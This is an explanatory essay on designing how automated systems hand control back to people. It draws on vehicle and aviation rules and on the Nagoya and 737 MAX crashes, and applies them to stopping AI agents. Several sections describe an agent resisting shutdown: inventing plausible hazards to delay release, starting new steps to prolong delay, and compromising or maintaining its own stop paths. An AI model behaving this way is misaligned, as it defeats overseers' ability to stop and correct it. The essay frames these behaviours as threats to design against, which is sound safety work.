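# Taking control back from automation that may not yield it

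## Deciding when the machine must let go at once and when it may delay

In a takeover, a person assumes control of a task that a machine is performing, such as driving a car or flying an aircraft. A release rule specifies what the machine must do after the person asks for control. If an authorised person asks while the machine is in state S, the machine must stop acting on the task within time T and leave the task in condition C. Under a rule of immediate release, T is as short as the hardware allows in every state. Under a rule with designed delay, T can be longer in certain states, because the designers permitted a late release there to avoid a hazard during the transfer. The same form of rule works for an agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, although its states are harder to measure than those of a car.

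### Where the driving levels divide

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, supplies much of the vocabulary road-vehicle engineers use. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and a table in it lists what the person and the system each do at every level. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road, and at Level 3 it does all the driving under limited conditions while a person stays ready to step in. At all three levels the system disengages immediately when the person asks.

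A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, and a Level 5 system does so wherever a competent human could drive. At both levels, the system "may delay" a disengagement that the user requests. According to the table, it disengages, if appropriate, only once a driver is already driving or the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. J3016 uses that term for a safe state, such as being stopped on the shoulder with the hazard lamps on.

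SAE International gives a reason for each half of the rule in section 8.9. At Level 3 the person has to be able to take over whenever something breaks, and the system doesn't monitor everything that can break. SAE's example is a broken suspension component. A driver who feels the car lurch has information that the software lacks, and if the software evaluated the request before letting go, it would do so without that information.

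At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the person requesting control may have been asleep a minute earlier. The system may delay handing over control to ensure a smooth transition or prevent a hazardous condition. For example, if the user asks for control while the car is rounding a tight curve on a motorway, the car releases control gradually as the user's steering shows that he or she is fully driving again. If the car is travelling at high speed in a convoy with small gaps between vehicles, it leaves the convoy before handing over control, because a human may be unable to drive safely at that spacing.

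On the curve, the person ends the delay by steering, while in the convoy the car ends it by determining that it is clear. Neither example includes a time limit, which is understandable in a document that imposes no requirements. The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no one measures it, so the permission to delay follows from the manufacturer's own description of its product.

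Supervising an agent involves both situations. Someone who set a coding agent to work an hour ago and has not followed each step resembles the Level 4 passenger, who needs a stable situation before taking over. If a colleague then tells them that the agent is working on the wrong server, they resemble the Level 3 driver with the broken suspension, for whom every second of delay adds harm. Under J3016, the rule depends on the level of the system. For agents, it makes more sense for the rule to depend on the state of the task at the moment of the request, because a single agent can pass through both situations within minutes.

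### Override under UN Regulation 157

Binding rules exist for a narrower class of vehicle, those with Automated Lane Keeping Systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers them, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The 01 series of amendments permits speeds up to 130 km/h.

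The regulation, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), distinguishes deactivation from override, in which a person's input prevails over the machine's while the machine is still engaged. A driver overrides the steering by turning the wheel with more than a set force for more than a set time. The threshold depends on whether the driver appears attentive, for example by looking at the road ahead. Braking harder than the system does also overrides it. Pressing the accelerator may too, but only as far as the system still meets the regulation's other requirements.

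Overriding the steering normally also switches the system off, as does overriding with the brake or accelerator while holding the wheel. The off switch must resist accidental presses, and the design must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off. After deactivation, the car may not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or driving it continuously. That last provision is worth copying for agents, because without it, switching off one process would satisfy the rule even if another continued the same work.

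The regulation's operative paragraphs limit the driver's ability to override the system, although UNECE states in the introduction that the driver can do so at any time. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay deactivation until the imminent collision risk has disappeared. It may also reduce or suppress the driver's input on any control if it has detected that the input creates an imminent collision risk. In a severe failure, the system may follow other strategies. The manufacturer must declare these beforehand, and a technical service, the body that tests and audits vehicles for approval, assesses whether they work.

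UNECE's grounds for keeping control are much narrower than J3016's "hazardous condition" because UNECE defines the risk by a physical quantity. A collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. For a stationary obstacle, ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 5 m/s², this is about 130 metres from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and about 28 metres from 60 km/h. Anyone who knows the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle can calculate whether it had grounds to keep control.

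Each car must carry a data recorder, which preserves some of the evidence for such a check. It logs any reduction or suppression of driver input, the start and end of every emergency manoeuvre, and each deactivation with its cause, along with the software version. There is no separate entry for when the driver asked for deactivation, so an investigator would have to infer the length of a delay from neighbouring entries. Their timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, so a three-second delay could appear as anything from one to five seconds. This may matter little for a car, but where the length of the delay is in dispute, the log must include the time of the request.

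The steering threshold is the hardest of these provisions to check, because the regulation requires only a "reasonable" threshold that the manufacturer can justify to the technical service. UNECE's general steering regulation, No. 79, has a better rule for the emergency steering function, which steers a car away from a collision, because a tester can check it with a force gauge. The driver must not need more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, to override the function.

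Vehicle regulators are still working on the question. A May 2026 document from the UN's working group on automated driving, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists deactivation among the existing provisions that need improvement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June. The United Nations (2026) circulated the accompanying draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. J3016 may also change, because ISO's technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised".

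### Limits on the pilot's stick

An airliner can be designed to limit a pilot's input without any transfer of control. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can move them less than the pilot commanded. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, loads and attitudes in which it flies safely.

In the normal mode of the Airbus A320's flight controls, the computers keep the load on the airframe between minus 1 and 2.5 times the force of gravity when the flaps are retracted. They also limit bank to 67 degrees and keep the wing below the angle to the oncoming air at which it would stall. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back can raise the nose only as far as these limits allow. Boeing designed the 777's controls to grow heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them.

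The case for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull as hard as possible without stalling or breaking the aircraft. The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may sensibly prefer overstressing a wing to hitting the ground. Both manufacturers can defend their choice because the limits are numbers fixed years before the flight, pilots learn them in training, and duplicated sensors measure whether the aircraft is within them. When the A320's computers detect that the sensor data no longer agree, the controls revert to a mode without most of these protections. The crew can also trigger this change by switching off the right computers. The pilot therefore gains authority when the measurements are in doubt. J3016's permission to delay has no such provision, and a release rule for agents could benefit from one.

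### When the agent judges the danger

All of these designs let a machine keep control because of a danger that the machine itself detects. This is tolerable in a car, because the software that decides whether a curve is tight has no goal that the answer could affect, and its mistakes are failures of sensing or calculation that testers can look for. SAE International declines to call such systems autonomous, partly because even the most advanced ones run on algorithms and obey users' commands. Under that assumption, letting the machine delay adds little risk.

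The assumption fails if an agent prefers to continue, whatever the source of that preference. When asked to stop, such an agent can reply that stopping now would corrupt the data, which is also what a cooperative agent would say in the middle of a delicate step. The person reading the reply cannot tell from the words which kind of agent wrote it, and both agents are complying with a rule like J3016's. Permission to delay protects people from a clumsy transfer of control, but it also allows evasion, in which the machine seems to comply while continuing its activity.

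Counting delays does not help much in telling whether an agent is reluctant to yield control. Suppose, for illustration, that a real hazard is present at 3 requests out of 10. A cooperative agent delays on those 3 and a reluctant one delays on all 10, so a single delay multiplies the odds of reluctance by 10/3. If an operator initially put the probability of reluctance at 1 per cent, it is now about 3 per cent. The increase is even smaller if a reluctant agent delays only when it has a plausible excuse. Checking independently whether the hazard exists is far more informative, because a cooperative agent will claim a hazard that isn't there only by mistake.

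One response is to ban delay altogether. Nobody then has to judge whether an excuse for delay is valid, and anyone can test compliance by timing the release. But an abrupt stop would damage some tasks, and people who expect a stop to ruin an afternoon's work will hesitate to order one. Whether a ban makes sense depends on whether engineers can break the task into steps that are each safe to abandon. Where they can, immediate release is the better rule, and designers should have to show that they tried to divide the task this way before they allow any delay.

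### What makes a delay checkable

For the states that remain, the rule needs a closed list of grounds for delay. "Risk of data loss" is too loose, because nearly every change to a database carries some such risk. "The application servers are split between two tables" is a better ground, because a query can confirm it. The agent must also be unable to create a ground after the request has arrived, or it could keep delaying by starting a new delicate step each time the last one ended. There is a modest precedent in UNECE's Regulation 157, under which a car should not start an ordinary lane change if a handover to the driver is known to fall due during the manoeuvre.

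A closed list of dangers will sometimes omit a real one, and an honest agent may be the only one to notice it. The rule can let the agent report the unlisted danger in its reply while it releases control. The person then decides whether to send it back to work. This loses some time in the rare case where the agent was right, but it prevents any agent from keeping control longer by describing a hazard persuasively.

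The deadline for release has to run from the person's request, on a clock that the agent cannot alter. Regulation 157 sets no time limit on a delay during an emergency manoeuvre, which ends when the collision risk disappears. A car can do without a limit because a collision risk usually resolves itself within seconds, but a software task can stay half-finished for hours, so an agent needs one. The regulation does specify a period of ten seconds, but for cases in which the system asks the driver to take over and gets no response. Except after a severe failure, UNECE requires the system to wait at least that long before it starts bringing the car to a halt, so that the driver has enough time to respond. A deadline on release has to be a maximum because it is meant to keep the person from waiting too long.

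The rule must then name the safe state. For example, the minimum risk manoeuvre in UNECE Regulation 157 requires the car to come to a standstill, keep its hazard lights on and stay put until someone drives it away manually, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted. A bystander could verify most of this. "When it is safe to stop" does not describe a state, so it leaves the agent to decide both what counts as safe and whether it has reached that state.

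Finally, something other than the agent, such as a person or a simple monitoring program, must judge whether a ground for delay holds. A second copy of the same model is a weak choice because it may share the first one's inclinations. The judge must get its facts from a source the agent cannot write to, and it must answer quickly because the time it takes counts towards the release time. If it cannot get the facts, the permission to delay should lapse, much as an airliner's protections switch off when its sensors disagree. For cars, the technical service does part of this judging before the vehicle goes on sale, but the software decides on the road. Advance approval is less adequate for an agent, which meets too many new situations.

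### An agent halfway through a database migration

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company has an agent move its customer records from an old table to a new one. The agent copies the rows in batches, then reconfigures six application servers one by one to write to the new table, and finally deletes the old table. It acts through a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out the actions the model chooses. Halfway through the move, an engineer asks for control.

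The effect of an instant stop depends on the step. Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If each batch is a transaction and the agent stops in the middle of one, the database discards the unfinished batch and the old table remains intact. During the deletion, an instant stop can only help. The switch-over is the dangerous step, because no single transaction covers both the database and the settings of six servers. If the agent stops after the third server, three servers write new orders to one table and three to the other, and the records diverge further with each order.

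| Step | Effect of an instant stop | Permitted delay (illustrative) | Who establishes the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rows in batches | The database discards one unfinished batch | None | Nobody needs to |
| Switching six servers to the new table | Servers write to different tables | Up to 20 seconds, to return all six to the old table | The harness reads the settings of the servers directly |
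| Deleting the old table | Prevents further deletion | None | Nobody needs to |

A rough rule for the middle row would have the harness read the settings of all six servers when it receives a request. If they agree, the agent has no reason to delay, and the harness accepts no more actions from it. If they differ, the harness accepts only actions that set a server back to the old table, for at most 20 seconds. The named safe state is "all six servers write to the old table". Before handing the task over, the harness also has to list any orders that reached only the new table, or the engineer will inherit a consistent system with some sales missing.

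Going back is better here than going forward. Finishing the switch-over would also end the split, but it would leave the company running on a table that nobody has inspected, perhaps the one that prompted the request. Going back also prevents the agent from using the delay to get closer to completing its task.

Returning six settings to known values needs no intelligence, so the engineers in the example can avoid the agent's delay altogether by writing a short script for the job before the migration starts. When a request comes, the harness cuts off the agent at once and runs the script. SAE International's J3016 describes a similar measure, called a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle itself makes a controlled stop after the driving system has disengaged or broken down. This approach works where engineers can foresee the closing steps. If only the agent has the information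 to unwind what it has done, as it might after an hour of improvised repairs, the company has to choose between a supervised delay and a messy stop.

### The time budget

How long a delay the rule can afford depends on everything else that has to happen before harm occurs:

request time + release time + time to regain control ≤ time available

The request time runs until the machine has received the order. The release time runs from then until the machine stops acting on the task. The time to regain control is how long the person needs to understand the situation and act on it. Suppose 10 seconds are available, the request takes 1 second and the person needs 6 seconds to regain control. Release may then take at most 3 seconds, with no margin for error.

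The time allowed for release depends heavily on how long the person needs to take over. If a slower person needs 8 seconds, release may take only 1. If someone needs 9, release must be instant. If they need longer, no release rule can help, and the machine or a script has to reach a safe state without waiting for anybody. Designers who work from the average person's time will exceed the time available when a slower person has to take over.

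The budget also shows when a permitted delay is too long. The 20 seconds allowed by the migration rule cannot fit into an allowance of 3 seconds. Software tasks often leave more time than driving does. Suppose the engineer notices wrong prices in the new table 10 minutes before the company sends out its invoices. If finding the right console takes 1 minute and understanding the state of the migration takes 7, release may take up to 2 minutes, so the 20-second delay fits. If the engineer noticed the error only 8 minutes before the invoices went out, the allowance would be zero. A good rule therefore also restricts when the agent may *enter* a state that takes long to leave. The harness would block the switch-over from starting shortly before the invoices go out, just as a car should not join a close convoy if its passenger will soon need to drive.

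Seconds are an incomplete measure of delay for software, because a machine can do so much in each one. Suppose 40 agents each make 2 tool calls a second, where a tool call is one action, such as running a command or changing a file. If they take 15 seconds to release control, they make 40 × 2 × 15 = 1,200 calls after the order to stop. Cutting the release time to 3 seconds still leaves 240 calls, and a single call can delete a database table.

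A maximum number of calls is therefore useful alongside the deadline. If the operator allows the whole group 10 more calls, the agents will use them up in an eighth of a second at the rate above. No person reacts that fast, and an agent still composing its next action may not read the order in time either, so the harness has to count the calls and refuse the eleventh. It also has to refuse anything outside the permitted closing actions from the first call onwards, because a limit on number alone would let an agent use its calls for any action.

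## Choosing a stop path, and what happened when automation held on

A release rule has no effect unless the order to stop reaches something that can stop the machine. The stop path is the chain of parts that carries the order from the person's action to the point where the machine stops. Engineers build four kinds of stop path. A person can send a command that the machine's controller executes, overpower the machine, cut its power, or let go of a control that someone must hold down for the machine to run. These differ mostly in how much the machine itself has to do for the stop to succeed.

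### Commands and force

An airline pilot who wants to fly by hand disengages the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel. For large aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires this button on each pilot's control wheel, and one on the thrust levers to disengage automatic thrust. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, recommends that a pilot be able to find the button without looking and press it without shifting grip.

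A stop command is quick and lets the machine finish tidily, but it works only if the controller receives it and acts on it. Whether a particular button has this weakness depends on the wiring behind it. A button that signals the autopilot computer needs the computer to be working properly, but one that cuts power to the clutch between the autopilot's motor and the controls does not involve the computer. Stop buttons for agents vary in the same way, though they could look identical on the screen. One that adds the word "stop" to the conversation works only if the model complies, while one that makes the harness block further tool calls does not depend on the model.

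The oldest safeguard against an autopilot that will not disengage is the pilot's own force. The autopilot moves the controls through motors, which designers can keep weak enough for a pilot to overpower. For helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires that one pilot be able to overpower the system and that each pilot have a means to disengage it. The rule for large aeroplanes requires that the autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew apply force against it, and that the crew be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force. It does not require that a pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

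Pushing hard on the controls can also disengage automation. The FAA advises that an autopilot should disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough to show they intend to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the control column while climbing into the seat. On some aircraft types, the agency has accepted 25 pounds (about 111 newtons) as the threshold, with higher forces for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds (when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away). A lower threshold makes the autopilot easier to stop but also easier to disconnect by accident, which is most dangerous near the ground.

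For an agent, the nearest equivalent to pushing against a motor is undoing its changes while it is still making them, but an agent that makes two tool calls a second will usually outpace an engineer. Administrators can partly make up for this by giving human accounts priority, so that the agent cannot access a file a person has locked. The override then depends on the permission system, which the agent must not be able to change.

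### Cutting the power

Factories rely heavily on removing power. Two international standards govern the practice: ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines. IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the stop immediately cuts power to the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a halt under control, with power available for braking, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
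- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a halt under control and the power stays on.

ISO 13850 permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. After a category 2 stop, only the controller keeps the machine still, so a controller fault could set it moving again beside someone who believes it is off. The emergency stop must take priority over every other function in all operating modes. A person has to reset it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine by itself, only permit a restart.

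The choice between the two permitted categories depends on what the machine does without power. A heavy roller in a paper mill may coast for a long time after a category 0 stop, and powered braking will halt it sooner. A category 1 stop therefore deliberately delays cutting the power so that the machine's own drive can brake it. Engineers can limit their reliance on the drive by adding a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed period, whether or not the machine has stopped.

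Power in these definitions means power to the actuators, and the controller may stay on. This distinction is useful for agents because they act through accounts, network connections and tools, which operators can withdraw while the model keeps running. The system can then still report what it was doing, which helps with the handback, the return of control together with what the person needs to continue or to stop safely. A pause that leaves the agent with working credentials corresponds to category 2, and the reasoning behind ISO 13850 counts against relying on it in an emergency.

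Cutting power is only useful if people can reach the control in time. If an aircraft's safety assessment shows that the crew need a second way to disengage the autopilot, the FAA accepts several, including the autopilot's own engagement switch and the trim switch on the control wheel, but not circuit breakers. The FAA gives no reason, but breakers are often on panels away from the pilots' hands, and a pilot under pressure could pull the wrong one.

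### Controls that someone has to hold

SAE International's J3016 gives an example of the remaining principle. A driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops. Machinery standards call this kind of button a hold-to-run control.

The advantage of a hold-to-run control is that the machine stops if the control's signal fails or if the person holding it faints or walks away. If the wire behind an ordinary stop button snaps, the machine keeps running, and nobody may notice until they need the button. The drawback is that someone has to keep holding the control, which removes much of the benefit of automation, and a person who holds a button for hours may do so without watching the machine. Hold-to-run also suits only machines that can stop safely at any moment, which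 includes a car creeping into a parking space but not an aircraft on approach.

For software, an operator can get a similar effect with credentials that expire unless a person renews them. The expiry period limits how much an agent can do after the last renewal. If credentials last 30 seconds and an agent makes 2 tool calls a second, it can make at most 60 more calls, and 40 such agents can make 2,400. A shorter period lowers these limits but requires more frequent renewals, and people who have to click every 5 seconds soon click out of habit.

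| Stop path | What the machine must do | If the stop signal is lost | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Receive the order and carry it out | It continues | A message telling the agent to stop |
| Force | Nothing, if its motors are weak enough | Not applicable | Human accounts that take priority over the agent's |
| Removal of power | Nothing in category 0; brake in category 1 | Depends on the circuit | Withdrawal of credentials and network access |
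| Hold-to-run | Nothing, if the control itself cuts the power | It stops | Credentials that expire unless a person renews them |

Emergency-stop circuits usually share the advantage of hold-to-run controls. Current flows through the button while the machine runs, and pressing the button interrupts it, so a broken wire also stops the machine.

### Failure to disengage as a fault

Paragraph (b) of section 25.1329 requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the autopilot or automatic thrust fails to disengage when the pilot commands it. The assessment must follow section 25.1309, the general rule on the safety of aircraft systems. Under that rule, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. A failure that would prevent a safe landing must be extremely improbable, which the FAA's guidance has long put at about one in a billion flight hours.

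For this assessment, the FAA advises manufacturers to consider a failure during the approach, when the crew has least time, and to ask whether the pilots could use an alternative means of disengagement. If the manufacturer concludes that a pilot could land by hand with the autopilot still engaged, it should demonstrate such a landing in a flight test. The alternative means has to be independent of the main button, within reach of both pilots, and reliable. Manufacturers also need to consider latent failures, which stay hidden until someone tries to use the part.

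The risk from a latent failure in a backup switch depends on how often mechanics test the switch. If it fails at a constant rate λ and they test it every τ hours, the average chance that it is broken when a pilot needs it is about λτ/2, a standard approximation. At an illustrative rate of one failure per million hours, testing every 1,000 hours gives a chance of 0.000001 × 1,000 / 2, or 1 in 2,000. Testing every 100 hours reduces it to 1 in 20,000.

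The formula assumes that the fault arrives at random and that whether the switch is broken has nothing to do with whether the pilot is about to press it. This is reasonable for a switch. The types of malfunction the FAA lists in the same document are consistent with it: a control may jump to full deflection, drift slowly away from the correct position, or oscillate. None of these faults changes its behavior because the crew has found another switch.

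Section 25.1329(b) addresses the right problem, but the method it prescribes was designed for parts that break. The method would not fit an agent that acts against a stop order, because that agent's failure to release control depends on the request itself. The agent might run for a million hours without incident if nobody asks for control, and those hours would provide very little evidence about what it would do if someone did. Even for machines without goals, the method can miss cases in which nothing has broken.

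### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. This put the aircraft into go-around mode and increased thrust. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but the crew did not manage to do so.

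Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one pilot engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot it was, or whether the other knew. The crew still wanted to land, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to lower the nose. But the autopilots were in go-around mode, which commanded a climb.

An airliner has two surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose. The elevators are hinged flaps that respond to the control wheel, and the stabiliser is the larger surface in front of them, which tilts more slowly to balance the aircraft over longer periods. On the A300-600R, a pilot who pushed hard enough mechanically disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser. As the first officer tried to lower the nose with the elevators, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close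 to its limit, in about 18 seconds.

So pushing gave the first officer control of the elevators but made the aircraft as a whole harder to control. In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms on the control wheel would have disconnected the autopilot. The designers had excluded go-around and the final phase of an automatic landing, when no amount of force would disconnect it. Airbus had described the override function as protection against an autopilot that behaved abnormally. The operating manual also warned pilots not to override an autopilot that was working normally, and the commission thought that crews could read the two statements as contradictory.

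The crew had other working stop paths. Each control wheel had a disconnect button, the autopilots had levers that a pilot could set to off, and moving the manual trim wheel disconnected the automatic trim. The crew could also have left go-around mode by selecting other modes for vertical and sideways guidance. The autopilots did disengage after about 30 seconds, but by then the stabiliser was near its limit, and it stayed there. The disconnection stopped the autopilots but failed as a handback, because the pilots received an aircraft badly out of balance and did not know it.

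Nine seconds after the disconnection, a second automatic function, the aircraft's stall protection, detected that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle and increased thrust. With the stabiliser tilted so far, the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over at about 510 feet and tried to continue the landing, then decided to climb away. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 57 seconds after the autopilots disconnected.

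The commission judged that no failure or malfunction had contributed to the accident. The autopilot was doing what its mode required and the button worked, so an assessment that looks for failures to disengage would have found nothing. The crew lacked the information that would have made them press the button. During development, Airbus had fitted a sound that warned of stabiliser movement in both automatic and manual flight. After British regulators asked it to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, Airbus disabled the sound whenever the autopilot was in command.

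Airbus had known of the problem, as pilots and autopilots had worked against each other in similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, the company issued a bulletin recommending a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied force to the controls in go-around mode too, at heights above 400 feet. China Airlines received the bulletin in July and decided to install the modification when the flight control computers next needed repair. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that, with the modification in place, the first officer's push would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the dangerous imbalance.

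A week after the crash, the Taiwanese authorities ordered China Airlines to make the change, and the airline completed it by September. French regulators made it compulsory in August, and Airbus reclassified it as mandatory in December. Even with the change, the autopilot could still tilt the stabiliser against the pilot's push during a go-around below 400 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended modifying the autopilot to disconnect at any height and in any mode. ISO 13850 similarly requires emergency stops to work in all modes.

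Section 25.1329(l) of the regulations, as adopted in 2006, forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it. The FAA gives the example of automatic trim that runs against the pilots and causes an unacceptable movement when the autopilot later disengages. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, an earlier FAA policy statement, cites several serious incidents and accidents in which an autopilot disconnected by itself while the aircraft was badly out of trim or in an unusual attitude.

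### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In the 737 MAX accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was approaching a stall. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, so disconnecting the autopilot, the most familiar way of taking control, could not stop it.

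Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), MCAS took its data from a single sensor, which was faulty, and Boeing had not disclosed the system to pilots. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS kept responding to a stall that was not happening.

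The captain could counter MCAS with a thumb switch on the control wheel, which moved the stabiliser electrically. Each press overrode MCAS, but five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could move the stabiliser again by up to 2.5 degrees, because the false reading was still there. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived. Pulling the control column back did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, that movement stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled this cutout for MCAS.

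The pilots had a working stop path in two switches on the console between them, which cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, used the switches and reached Jakarta. They recorded the fault incompletely, so nobody repaired it. According to Euronews (2019), the investigators found that pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the automated control system. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure. The faulty sensor that started the movement also set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. These warnings made it harder for the crew to work out which switches would stop the movement.

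Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* recounts that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, less than five months after the Lion Air accident. All 157 people on board died. Pilots by then had instructions to use the cutout switches. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators shows that this crew did so about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches worked, and the next MCAS command did not move the stabiliser.

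But the stabiliser stayed roughly where MCAS had left it, so the aircraft still tended to pitch nose-down. With the power off, the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, and at high speed the air pressing on the tail can make that wheel too stiff to turn. The first officer reported that it was not working. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two switches cut only the automatic commands and left the pilots' thumb switches working, but on the MAX either switch cut both. About two and a half minutes after the crew cut the power, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, which implies that the power was back on. MCAS then acted once more, and the aircraft dived.

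The crew in the first crash did not know to use the pair of switches that served as the stop path. The crew in the second crash used the same switches, but doing so cut off the powered control they needed to correct the aircraft's position. A company that stops an agent by freezing every account on a damaged server could have the same problem if its engineers need those accounts to repair the damage.

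Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Before US regulators allowed it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to stay inactive if they disagreed. MCAS could now act only once each time the readings rose too high, and a pilot could always counter it with the control column alone. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. The main correction after Nagoya had made the automation easier to stop, whereas Boeing mostly limited what it could do before anyone stopped it. Such limits are useful for agents because they work even when the stop path does not.

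Both systems followed fixed rules and had no goals of their own, although their behaviour could have looked like resistance to the people in the cockpit. The autopilot at Nagoya was in the wrong mode and moved the stabiliser further the longer the first officer pushed. MCAS was acting on a false reading and activated again five seconds after each correction. Once the crew of the Ethiopian aircraft cut the power, MCAS did not switch to another way of lowering the nose. Nobody can assume that an agent with many tools and the goal of finishing its task would also stop there.

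### When one cause affects two stop paths

Designers usually respond to an unreliable stop path by adding a second one. How much the second path helps depends on whether the two fail for separate reasons. Suppose path A fails at 1 per cent of requests and path B at 0.1 per cent. If their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 requests. At the other extreme, every cause that disables B also disables A. Both then fail together as often as B does, once in 1,000 requests. The same two components, with the same individual test results, can be a hundred times less reliable as a pair.

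Most designs fall between the extremes, and even a rare common cause can account for most joint failures. Suppose a power failure that disables both paths coincides with 1 request in 10,000, and all other failures are independent. If A and B keep the same overall failure rates, they fail together about 11 times in 100,000 requests. Ten of those 11 come from the power failure, so improving either path alone would barely reduce the total.

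In the accidents, the common cause was often the crew's misunderstanding. At Nagoya, the disconnect button, the off levers and the trim wheel were separate equipment, but all depended on two pilots who did not know that the stabiliser had moved. Engineers who multiply the switches' failure rates leave out the chance that the person choosing between them is mistaken. A second supervisor who watches different information, or an automatic limit that needs no supervisor, adds more independence than a third switch on the same panel.

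An agent that can affect both paths is also a common cause, but unlike a power failure, it may make each path fail more often than it would by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent yields to 99 per cent of requests and resists the other 1 per cent. The paths fail at their ordinary rates when it yields, but when it resists, path A fails half the time and path B a fifth of the time. Assume also, in the designers' favour, that the two failures are still independent in each case.

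| Agent's behaviour | Share of requests | Path A fails | Path B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Resists | 1% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| All requests | 100% | 1.49% | 0.299% | 0.101% |

An engineer who tested each path separately would see only modest changes, with path A failing on about 1.5 per cent of requests instead of 1, and path B on 0.3 per cent instead of 0.1. If those failures were independent, both paths would fail together about once in 22,000 requests. The true rate is about once in 990, because the failures cluster in the few cases in which the agent resists. No number of separate tests can reveal this.

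With the same numbers, adding a third path reduces the risk far more if the agent cannot affect that path. Suppose first that the agent can affect it in the same way as path A, so that the third path fails at 1 per cent of requests when the agent yields and at half of them when the agent resists. All three paths then fail together about once in 2,000 requests, so the extra path only halves the risk. If the agent cannot affect the third path, and that path always fails at 1 per cent of requests, all three fail together about once in 99,000 requests, so the extra path reduces the risk a hundredfold.

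A stop path of this kind can be crude. Credentials that expire unless a person renews them would qualify if another organisation's servers enforce the expiry and the agent's accounts have no authority over those servers. The operator would also have to keep the renewal out of any software the agent maintains. Otherwise, an agent asked to maintain the whole system would also be maintaining its own stop path.

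## Estimating whether an agent has reason to keep control

The agent in the last table resisted 1 per cent of requests, but that figure was only an illustration. A designer needs some way to judge whether the real figure is near zero, as it is for an autopilot, or much higher. Decision theorists approach this by working out when an agent with goals would gain by keeping control. They say an agent prefers an outcome if it acts as though it wants that outcome, so their results do not depend on whether a language model has desires in any deeper sense.

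### Why most goals favour staying on

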